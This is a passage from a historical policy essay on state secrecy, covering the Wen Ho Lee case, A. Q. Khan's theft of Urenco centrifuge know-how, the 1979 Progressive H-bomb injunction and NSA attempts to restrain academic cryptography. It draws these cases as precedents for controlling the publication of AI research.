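Officials have also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In 1947 an AEC memorandum told staff to keep secret any documents on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. During and after the war, doctors working with the bomb programme had injected patients with plutonium, in most cases without their informed consent. The full story emerged only in the 1990s, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary ordered large releases of old records. She also released most of the secret research on fusion driven by lasers or particle beams, figures for stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium, and a complete list of American nuclear tests and their yields.

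Overclassification, or keeping secret what could safely be public, also has less sinister causes. Officials may lose their jobs for releasing something dangerous but rarely suffer for withholding something harmless. Restricted Data is also secret by default, so it stays secret if nobody acts. The 1998 regulations were supposed to correct this by telling officials not to classify information if they had significant doubt about the need, but Quist questions whether the Act allows them that discretion. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that O'Leary's successors were more like her predecessors than like her, and that a determined leader achieves more than an improvement in the wording of the rules.

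Defenders of the system have a serious argument for accepting some excess secrecy, which is that officials can release an unneeded secret later but nobody can recall a published weapon design. Bethe believed that the hydrogen bomb involved a real secret, though he thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb had not. Even the Federation of American Scientists, a long-standing critic, accepts that some technical data should stay secret. The argument is much weaker for test lists and medical records, which would not help anyone build a bomb. Unneeded secrets may also make staff take the important ones less seriously, as Ford's dispute over his memoir suggests.

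### Who attracts suspicion

Investigators decide which backgrounds seem risky, and their assumptions have sometimes been prejudices. For decades officials treated homosexuality as a reason to deny clearances, partly on the theory that gay employees were open to blackmail, though it was the threat of dismissal that made blackmail possible. In 1995 President Clinton banned discrimination by sexual orientation, race or national origin in decisions about access to classified information. The guidelines still treat foreign relatives and contacts as a legitimate concern, which affects immigrants and their children most.

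Wen Ho Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan, had worked at Los Alamos for about two decades when investigators began to suspect him of giving China information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had him dismissed in March 1999, two days after the *New York Times* reported the suspected theft. The FBI never found evidence that Lee had spied for China, but it did find that in the 1990s he had copied large files of weapons codes from the laboratory's secure computers to an unsecured network and to portable tapes, several of which were missing.

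In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 offences under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act, many of which carried a possible life sentence. Lee said he had made the copies to protect his work against computer failures. Prosecutors later suggested he had feared losing his job and wanted the files to help him find another abroad. Government witnesses said the codes could alter the world's strategic balance, but John Richter, a retired weapons designer, testified that nearly all the science in them was already public.

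Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case began to collapse when an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee's behaviour. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge released him and apologized for how the government had treated him. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks of his personal information.

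Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said investigators had focused on Lee largely because he was ethnically Chinese. Officials who had led the inquiry denied it. Some Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories, which made it harder for the laboratories to recruit from a group they needed. Lee had nevertheless broken important rules. He held a Q clearance and needed to use the codes, and for years neither his managers nor the laboratory's computer controls stopped him from copying them.

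The early focus on one man also distracted investigators from other possible sources of the W88 information. According to Vrooman, documents containing it had gone to hundreds of addresses across the government, the armed forces and their contractors. Investigators have never publicly established who gave the information to China.

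## A. Q. Khan and the European centrifuge industry

In the 1960s the AEC had ended private American research on gas centrifuges by asking four companies to stop. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands instead developed the centrifuge commercially. They signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and the next year their companies formed Urenco, a consortium to enrich uranium for power stations. The governments wanted to keep the machine's design secret, but they needed private firms in three countries to develop and build it. One of those firms employed Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, who went home with enough knowledge to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold the technology to other countries, including Iran and Libya.

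### A secret with a supply chain

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. A long series of centrifuges can raise the share of uranium-235 to the level needed for reactor fuel or, eventually, for a bomb.

An early Urenco brochure, kept by the Dutch nuclear archive Laka Foundation, advertised that centrifuge plants could be small, quick to build and use little electricity. These features also make a plant easy to hide. In 1960 the American contractor Union Carbide had concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small plant, though it would need experienced foreign help to do so quickly, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Secrecy about centrifuges could therefore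 delay a determined government, but probably not stop it permanently.

Three organizations stood between Khan's employer and the governments that owned the centrifuge secret. As David Albright explains in *Peddling Peril*, Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering consultancy, in May 1972. FDO was part of Werkspoor, a private contractor to Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), which controlled all Dutch centrifuge work and was the Dutch partner in Urenco.

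### Past the limits of a clearance

A joint committee of the three partner governments had to approve anyone from a fourth country who was to work on the project, a rule that should have stopped Khan at the start. Nobody told the committee about Khan, and a security officer later had to retire because of it, according to *Part 1* (2021), an online guide to the affair.

*Part 1* gives two conflicting accounts of Khan's clearance. In one, he was cleared only to "restricted", a much lower grade than secret, and his employer, FDO, gave him secret documents because it misread his clearance. In the other, he was cleared to secret, which would mean that Dutch officials had cleared him at a level the partner governments had never agreed to.

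FDO hired Khan to study metals but also used him as a translator. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce at its plant in Almelo, and several days in a part of the site known as the "brain box". The need-to-know rule would have limited a metallurgist to the parts about metals, but a translator has to read every page. Urenco needed translation because its engineers in three countries had to share designs. A single national laboratory would have had much less to translate.

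Security at Almelo was weak in other ways. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, the centrifuge building had a snack shop, workers without full clearance regularly passed through, and colleagues did not find it odd to see Khan walking around with a notebook.

FDO needed English versions of reports on how to manufacture certain parts, and Khan offered to have his wife translate them. He took the reports home, including some that officials had classified as confidential. These details come from a secret Dutch report of July 1979, which the radio programme VPRO Argos quoted in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005). FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, later listed for the investigators which reports Mr or Mrs Khan had translated. The same person had to protect FDO's secrets and keep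 its projects staffed while Urenco's customers were waiting for enriched uranium, which may help explain why nobody refused Khan's convenient offer.

### What Khan took with him

Officials from several ministries conducted the Dutch government's inquiry, known as the Bos report. The ministries released the report in December 2005 at parliament's request, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*. In the secret version of July 1979, the investigators concluded that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge, possibly including the 4M, then the most advanced Dutch design. VPRO Argos considered "possibly" too weak, because an attachment listed Khan's work on the 4M, including translation, research on metals and tests of welded pipes.

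Parliament received a milder account in February 1980. That account omitted the 4M and contained very little about what Khan might have taken, according to *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a page on Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website about nuclear energy.

Dutch ministers were still cautious when the lower house of parliament debated the case in January 2006. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the minister of economic affairs, said that Khan had probably taken no blueprints but had left with contacts among Urenco's suppliers and knowledge of what they made. Farah Karimi, an opposition member, replied that international inspectors had found blueprints in Iran that reportedly matched Dutch ones. Older evidence also counts against the minister's view. Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, told officials in 1976 that Khan had asked him the year before to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house.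 If Veerman was right, the drawings had already left the plant, and Khan could have returned every original and kept copies.

Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, cites the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel* for the view that Khan took the technology of three centrifuge models and know-how from a later one, the 4M. The dispute over blueprints may matter less than it seems, because a buyer cannot learn from a drawing which firm can make a part to the required precision. Khan had also worked beside centrifuge engineers for three and a half years, long enough to acquire some of the practical judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi consider essential in weapons design.

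The Dutch government still considered the supplier list valuable enough to protect in 2005. Before releasing the Bos report, officials removed the names of suppliers and details of important components, which Brinkhorst said would together amount to a shopping list. Pakistan had already used such knowledge. According to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, the public report of 1980 described the export of 6,500 tubes of a special hard type from the Netherlands. A warhead laboratory also buys parts from outside, but Urenco depended on commercial firms that were free to look for other customers, and some of them presumably knew a good deal about the centrifuge from the parts they made.

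### The warnings

In 1975 a security official at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs had Khan taken off centrifuge work, but FDO kept him on its staff. Officials made limited inquiries and found no reason to go further. Around the end of the year he went to Pakistan, apparently on holiday, and didn't come back to work. His employment formally ended in March 1976.

Veerman had by then tried to raise the alarm, though it is unclear how plainly. According to *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a review by the Dutch interior ministry, he twice telephoned FDO's parent company in 1975 without giving his name and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976, during a car journey, he told his supervisor he was surprised that a foreigner could see information for which he himself had needed a security check.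 He spoke in general terms because he knew the supervisor got on well with Khan.

Veerman first gave a detailed account in September 1976, about nine months after Khan had left, at a meeting with the parent company's management. An officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, was present. Veerman later told the police he had informed his superiors while Khan was still at FDO. The two anonymous calls partly support this, but the 1979 inquiry dated his warning to September 1976.

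In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph material that was a state secret. By Veerman's account, a director asked him several times for the letter and said it would be better to burn it, since it could endanger FDO if the police got it. Veerman refused. That October, FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that his reports had led to his dismissal. The Dutch interior ministry found no sign that the state had helped arrange the dismissal.

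Several organizations therefore knew part of what had happened, as the table shows. Its sources are the interior ministry's review, the 2006 debate, *Part 1* and British parliamentary records.

| Organization | What it knew or did | When |
|---|---|---|
| FDO | Gave Khan the translations, then saw his written request for state secrets | To 1975; mid-1977 |
| Ministry of Economic Affairs | Had Khan taken off centrifuge work | 1975 |
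| BVD | Heard Veerman's suspicions, and received Khan's letters almost three years later | September 1976; July 1979 |
| Joint committee of the three governments | Never received the request to approve Khan, and later agreed to review security | 1972; June 1979 |
| Public prosecutors | Had no contact with Veerman in the early years, and registered a case against Khan | 1981 |

The British government also learned late. In January 1980 the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to tell their partners about the breaches. She replied only that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far officials in The Hague had understood the importance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980).

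Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister in 2006, argued that Dutch prosecutors had delayed because they needed firm evidence of a crime and had only suspicions until 1979, when it emerged that Pakistan was working on enrichment. Karimi thought this too generous, because officials had known enough by the mid-1970s to investigate properly and acted only after a German television team reported on the case. Her criticism seems fair for the period after September 1976, when the BVD had a named witness, but it is weaker for 1975, when the known warnings were two anonymous calls and the ministry's own doubts.

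Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, offered another explanation, that the Central Intelligence Agency had intervened in the case. Donner said he had found no trace of this in the files. The court's criminal file was missing by then, probably because officials had destroyed it under the normal rules. But Donner said a criminal file would be the last place to look for evidence of foreign intelligence work.

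### A conviction that did not last

By the time prosecutors opened their case, Khan was in Pakistan, which would not extradite him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence on 14 November 1983. An appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had gone to an address where he was not living. The judges did not reject the evidence against him. In June 1986 prosecutors decided not to prosecute him again because the events were long past and he was still out of reach.

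According to Kernenergie in Nederland, the Dutch government declared Khan unwelcome but let him visit at least three times on humanitarian grounds. He also came secretly, and the authorities detained and expelled him in December 1988. Prosecutors could have reopened the case during one of these visits, so distance alone doesn't explain why he escaped punishment.

Dutch courts did little more to the people and companies that had stayed in the Netherlands. They acquitted FDO and a second company in 1984. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and friend of Khan who supplied Pakistan's programme, received 12 months in prison in 1985. In December 2005, another court sentenced him to a year in prison for illegal exports, with eight months suspended, and fined him €100,000. Donner explained that Dutch law did not make it a separate crime to help another country develop a nuclear weapon. American penalties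 for passing on Restricted Data are much harsher, but the United States could not have imposed them on someone in Pakistan either.

### Bad enforcement, or the wrong kind of workforce?

The case for blaming enforcement is strong. The partners already had a rule about staff from other countries, and following it did not require anyone to foresee that Pakistan would want a bomb. If FDO or Dutch officials had followed it, the committee could have rejected Khan in 1972. Ordinary supervision would have kept classified reports out of his house. Frank Slijper (2004) blames security problems and both deliberate and unwitting help from former teachers and colleagues. FDO may also have been careless before Khan arrived, since it emerged in 1987 that two Czechoslovak trainees might have had access to its secret centrifuge research from 1968.

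Cleared weapons staffs have failed in similar ways. Los Alamos accepted Britain's word about Klaus Fuchs, much as Urenco's partners relied on the Dutch, and Wen Ho Lee copied weapons codes for years without anyone stopping him. The United States had also been clearing company staff for nuclear work since the 1940s, so private employment was not the deciding factor. Urenco remained a commercial, multinational company after the affair, and Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that it had greatly improved its security since then. If he was right, better enforcement was possible with a similar workforce.

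Brinkhorst also said in the ministers' defence that centrifuge technology had not been secret until the early 1970s. That may explain some old habits at FDO, although American officials had been pressing their allies to classify the technology since 1960, according to the National Security Archive. His point doesn't excuse what happened between 1972 and 1975, when FDO was handling classified documents.

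Still, Urenco's structure made good enforcement harder. In the American weapons complex, one department both grants and suspends clearances. No single body had that authority over Khan. His employer, FDO, knew what he was reading, a ministry had doubts about him, and a committee of three governments had the power to exclude him but didn't know he was there. Once FDO learned of the problem, it also had a commercial reason to keep quiet, because a scandal could lose it contracts or bring a prosecution. A weapons laboratory may also want to hide its mistakes, but it answers to the department that investigates them.

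Taking Khan off centrifuge work in 1975 stopped him from learning more, but he still had the knowledge he had already gained. During the Manhattan Project, the Army could draft a suspect and post him to northern Canada, but the Dutch authorities could not hold a foreign civilian on suspicion. Khan could return to Pakistan, where his knowledge would make him a national hero.

In 2006, members of parliament asked whether the Netherlands should ban the transfer of such knowledge, or turn away students and researchers from suspect countries. Brinkhorst answered that a general ban would also catch useful work, such as research on animal diseases that could serve as weapons. He added that Dutch employers needed foreign experts, including many from India, which had nuclear weapons and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He preferred to screen individuals and license exports, but he conceded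 that knowledge in people's heads was much harder to control than goods.

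## The Progressive case: when people without clearances publish, 1979

Abdul Qadeer Khan learned about centrifuges from classified reports that his employer gave him, but Howard Morland, an American journalist and activist, never held a security clearance. In early 1979 he wrote an article explaining the principle of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Wilson writes that the article was accurate enough that the government went to court to stop it. A judge forbade publication in March, but the government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper had printed another outsider's account.

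### How an outsider worked it out

Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. He also visited weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, usually telling the staff who he was and why he had come. The work took about six months. Morland hoped explaining the weapons would encourage more people to question them.

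Someone may have told him a classified fact, by accident or on purpose. But compartmentalization gives little protection against his method even when everyone follows the rules. An employee who knows one part of a subject can answer a harmless question about it, and a visitor who has talked to many employees can combine the answers.

The government found out about the article because Samuel Day, the managing editor, sent drafts to outside reviewers. One copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the magazine not to publish. When the editors dismissed his advice, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy.

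The magazine also delivered the article to the department on 27 February and asked officials to check its accuracy. The federal judge Robert Warren (1979) recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that an assistant secretary offered on 2 March to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. Erwin Knoll, the editor, told the officials he was incredulous that a writer with Morland's limited background could have uncovered such an important secret, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. On 7 March, Warren wrote, the magazine's lawyer said it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

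Unlike a weapons designer, Morland did not have to submit his manuscript for prepublication review. If the editors had sent the article straight to the printer, the government might have learned of it only when the magazine went on sale.

### The arguments on each side

*Prior restraint* is government action that stops someone from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that it violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court accepted that a government might stop a newspaper from reporting troop movements in wartime, but it allowed few other exceptions. In 1971 the court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Potter Stewart's test was whether publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

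The government argued that parts of the article were born classified, so it made no difference that Morland had written them himself. The Atomic Energy Act also allowed a court to forbid disclosure in advance. The government's lawyers accepted that some of Morland's facts were public, but said that the core of the article was new and that even public facts could cause serious harm once combined. Hans Bethe, whose own magazine article officials had cut in 1950, supported them in a sworn statement. He did not believe that scientists outside the weapons programme knew the concepts Morland described.

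The magazine's lawyers replied that any diligent person could find the same information, that the harm was conjecture, and that the country was not at war. In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, Knoll claims that thousands of people around the world already knew the so-called secrets. He wanted to show that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security.

The editors had difficulty answering the government's evidence because much of it was secret. Their lawyers obtained clearances to read it but could not tell their clients what they had read. Morland and the editors declined clearances because they would have had to sign agreements not to publish the article. Two scientists in the case, Richtmyer and Schwartz, also refused clearances on principle, according to *The United States vs. The Progressive*. A weapons designer needs a clearance to do her job, but a clearance would have done little for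 Morland except oblige him to keep quiet about his own work.

### The judge's reasoning

Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until the case was decided. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

He found concepts in the article that were vital to the weapon and that he could not find in public sources. He did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from it, because that requires a large industry and talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. As an example, he cited an oversight about chain reactions that French physicists made in the late 1930s, which nobody noticed for about a year.

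Warren also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test. That is weak evidence that the idea was hard to discover, since he also said that a country needs factories and scientists to build one.

The Pentagon Papers ruling was the main obstacle to an injunction. Warren answered that those papers were historical and that the government had shown little harm from them beyond embarrassment. Above all, no specific statute had covered them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covered Morland's article. But he also concluded that he could have issued the injunction without the Act. If he was right, a court could stop the publication of dangerous AI research even though AI has no equivalent of Restricted Data. No higher court has reviewed his conclusion.

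He argued mainly by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would violate important rights, but someone could later correct the error, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war, and then "the right to publish becomes moot". He also saw no plausible reason people needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

This comparison is mostly about how bad each mistake would be, not how likely it was. The same reasoning would let a government stop almost any publication by describing a terrible enough outcome, however remote. Warren considered appointing independent experts but decided they would only add to the opinions on both sides, so no neutral expert estimated how much time the article would save a foreign weapons programme. Building a hydrogen bomb also takes years, which makes it hard to call the harm immediate.

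The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement out of court and warned that research on recombinant DNA might one day raise the same conflict. Before ruling, Warren offered to appoint five mediators with clearances, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, but the magazine turned the offer down. The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reported that the magazine's lawyer, Earl Munson, told the court the editors felt their First Amendment rights were not negotiable.

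The editors' decision to publish fits the unilateralist's curse better than Joliot's did in 1939. Knoll and most of his critics wanted to prevent nuclear war, but they disagreed about whether the article would help. Leading figures in the Federation of American Scientists and the Union of Concerned Scientists asked him not to publish, and the *Washington Post* urged him to drop the disputed passages. Even Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret. An editor who imagined a vote among these people, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, would have held back. Knoll objected that these critics had not read the article. That weakens the case for deferring to them, though letting them read it would have increased the number of people who knew what it contained.

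### How the information came out

The injunction applied only to the magazine, its staff and its agents. In April physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory near Chicago, wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that revealed the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The physicists were also worried that officials had confirmed, by fighting the case, that Morland was largely right, which a reader of the public sources could not otherwise have known. The attempt at secrecy had itself revealed information, as the silence of the physics journals had to Georgy Flerov.

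Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented the editors, then found that an official report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library contained details of hydrogen bombs. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused on 15 June, ruling that a mistaken declassification did not put a document in the public domain. The defendants were not allowed to read his opinion. Knoll wrote that the government eventually admitted that two of the three concepts it wanted to protect were already public, and said Morland had got the third wrong.

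The magazine's lawyers also tried to speed up their appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court refused their request on 2 July in *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979) because they had taken nearly three months over their own brief before asking the appeals court to hurry. The justices did not consider whether the injunction was lawful.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had never seen Morland's article. In late August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, explaining what he had deduced from public sources, and sent copies to several newspapers. Some refused to give the letter to the government. On Saturday 15 September the Justice Department obtained an order against one of them, the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley. The next day the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed the whole letter.

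The government announced on 17 September that it was dropping both cases. The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) quotes Justice Department spokesman Terrence Adamson as saying that the letter had exposed all three concepts and that the material was now in the public domain. Knoll thought the government wanted a face-saving way out because it expected to lose. Three appeals judges had heard the case on 13 September, and newspapers had reported that most of the department's lawyers working on it wanted to drop it. Both explanations could be true, since after the letter appeared the government had little left to protect and still risked a ruling against the Act.

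### Why stopping one holder no longer helped

By mid-September a good many people could have published something that the government considered secret.

| Holders | What they had | Did the injunction against the magazine cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Morland and the editors | The article | Yes |
| Rathjens, other readers of the draft, an anonymous caller and someone in Australia | Copies of the article | Probably not |
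| The Argonne physicists and seven newspapers | A guide to published sources | No |
| Rotow and other users of the Los Alamos library | An official weapons report | Perhaps Rotow, since he worked for the ACLU |
| Hansen and the newspapers that received his letter | The letter | No, although the *Daily Californian* was under a separate order |

Some of these holders may overlap, but there were at least a dozen people, groups and newspapers, not counting the weapons programme's cleared staff. If each of 12 holders had the 16% chance of publishing used in the earlier examples, the chance that at least one would publish would be 88%. An order silencing one of them would lower that chance only to 85%, and silencing two would lower it to 83%.

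The real holders were not equally likely to publish. Rathjens had tried to prevent publication, while Hansen sent his letter to the press. The lawsuit probably made publication more likely, because it drew attention to the subject and gave people a reason to prove the government wrong. Knoll described hobbyists who were determined to show that the information was not secret.

The injunction restrained the people it covered. When the anonymous caller offered to arrange publication of Morland's manuscript, the editors begged him not to. But an American court had no such power over someone abroad who had a copy. When the copy turned up in Australia, the U.S. government sent two officials there to investigate.

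### What the courts left undecided

The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue. The magazine's lawyers had asked the judges to rule even though the government had dropped the case, because it could use the Act again and drop the next case too. But the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, contains only the word "dismissed", with no opinion.

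No higher court therefore decided whether the government can treat a private person's own work as secret from the moment it is created, or whether a judge may block its publication in advance. During the appeal, the government also claimed that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. The judges never ruled on that claim, which matters for any scientific paper and came up again in later cases about encryption code.

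Other judges may find Warren's opinion persuasive, but they don't have to follow a trial court's preliminary ruling, especially one whose injunction an appeals court has lifted. The First Amendment Encyclopedia nevertheless says that the opinion still provides precedent. The criminal penalties remained untested because the Justice Department announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone over the two cases.

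Uncertainty about the law may itself discourage publication. By September 1979 the case had cost *The Progressive* $150,000 in legal fees, and Knoll called the financial effect catastrophic, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. A university researcher without a legal fund might back down as soon as officials threatened to sue.

To stop a researcher outside government from publishing, officials would have to learn of a paper before it appeared and reach everyone who had a copy. In 1979 the editors submitted the article to officials nine days before the government sued, and their monthly magazine still had to be printed. An AI researcher can post a method online without telling anyone, and readers in other countries can copy it within minutes.

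## Cryptography moves from the NSA to universities and companies, 1975–2000

The government sued *The Progressive* under the Atomic Energy Act, but it had no comparable law for cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. In the mid-1970s academics began to publish methods that American intelligence officials wanted to keep secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, tried to restrain the academics through patent law, research grants and eventually requests. Cryptography is probably the closest precedent for AI, because it had been the work of people with security clearances for decades before universities and companies took it up.

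### How the monopoly ended

According to an internal NSA history from 1981, the agency had a near-monopoly on American cryptography from the early 1950s until about 1970. Then businesses began to need encryption. In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM how to secure cash dispenser transactions, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a once-secret history of the agency. Computer fraud worried other banks, and the Privacy Act of 1974 required federal departments to protect the personal data they held.

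Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) dominated cryptography in much the same way, and its staff were the first to make the most important discovery. In 1970 James Ellis worked out that two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same idea, *public-key cryptography*, in November 1976. Each person has two related keys and publishes one. Anyone can encode a message with the published key, but only the private key can decode it. The 1976 paper also introduced digital signatures, which let a reader check who sent a message, as Bomgardner notes in *Non-Secret Encryption*.

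In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a working system, now called RSA. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. If the primes are 3 and 11, the owner publishes their product, 33. A sender encodes the message 4 by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 31. The owner uses the primes to calculate the exponent for decoding, which is 7. Raising 31 to the seventh power and again taking the remainder gives back 4. Real systems needed primes of about a hundred digits.

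*Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and other participants for Stanford's magazine. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secret material. GCHQ's secrecy had therefore kept Ellis's idea from the public for about six years, until Diffie and Hellman discovered it independently.

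### A warning about arms exports

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing cryptography research could break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

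Inside the agency, Meyer had already proposed using export law this way, but a Senate committee found that he had sent the letter on his own initiative. He thought he was protecting secrets, but the letter caused a scandal that damaged the agency. He had written it on the first day of Admiral Bobby Inman's term as director, and Inman had to deal with the scandal.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he and his students could still present their work at an IEEE conference that October. Schwartz thought they could, because the rules on classified information did not seem to cover their research and a prosecution under export law might violate the First Amendment. But he warned Hellman that if a court convicted him, Stanford could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Schwartz also advised against letting the students speak, because the university might find it harder to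 justify paying their legal bills than Hellman's. The students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood on stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

Hellman had earlier tried to avoid conflict by asking the NSA which subjects he should stay away from. Its staff would not tell him, because a list of dangerous subjects would have shown outsiders which codes the agency could break or relied on. As a result, a researcher who wanted to cooperate could not find out which subjects to avoid.

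### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave officials a stronger power over people who applied for patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office forbade him to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order included no reason, end date or instructions for appealing.

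The Patent Office sent a similar order to Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who wanted to sell an inexpensive voice scrambler. A declassified account, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), reports that the NSA's research directorate and the directorate responsible for protecting American communications had both opposed secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that many similar systems were already public. The operations directorate wanted an order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". This looks like the unilateralist's curse in the form of a veto, since one directorate's concern led to an order that two others opposed.

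Nicolai's group first asked for permission to discuss the patent with an adviser. When that failed, they took their story to *Science*, which published it on 8 September 1978, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The government lifted their order the next month. It had withdrawn Davida's in June after widespread protests.

Secrecy orders applied only to inventors who sought a patent, so the Patent Office could not use them to stop a mathematician from sending a paper straight to a journal. The government can still issue these orders, and 5,915 were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2020, according to Federation of American Scientists figures quoted by the same reader.

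### Grants and a weaker standard

Most serious academic research on cryptography depended on government money. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, agreed to show relevant proposals to the NSA but refused to accept objections unless the NSA gave reasons. The NSA's reviewers missed the most important proposal because Rivest had described his plans in such general terms, and they approved the grant he used to develop RSA.

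In 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the likely results of new proposals by Rivest and Adleman would harm national security, and suggested that they seek NSA funding instead. Adleman feared that the NSA would then classify his work. The NSF funded him itself but required him to submit any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant, which delayed the award until MIT and the NSF agreed on new wording in September 1981.

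The NSA had more success in influencing which codes people used. In the mid-1970s it helped IBM and the National Bureau of Standards develop the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, for commercial use and unclassified government data. It gave IBM's Walter Tuchman a clearance so that he could work with its staff. The NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and it compromised with IBM on 56. Removing one bit halves the number of possible keys, so DES had 1/256 as many as IBM's version and 256 times as many as the NSA wanted.

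Hellman and other critics argued that someone with about $9 million could break DES. According to the NSA's 1981 history, its analysts knew no method better than trying every key. DES may have been a sensible compromise for banks whose likely attackers had little money. But it also discouraged companies from developing stronger systems that the NSA would have struggled to break, without requiring any academic to keep quiet.

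### Inman's appeal to the researchers

Inman first hoped for a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison terms for offenders. Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer controls on trade and research, and Johnson calls the draft "dead on arrival". According to the agency's own history, officials made half-hearted comparisons with the Atomic Energy Act, but the public did not see codes as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons.

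Inman also visited the researchers. At Berkeley, he and a hostile group of professors talked past each other for an hour. The vice chancellor then asked the professors to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the risk. After that, they began to discuss compromises, and the faculty asked for an intermediary that both sides could trust.

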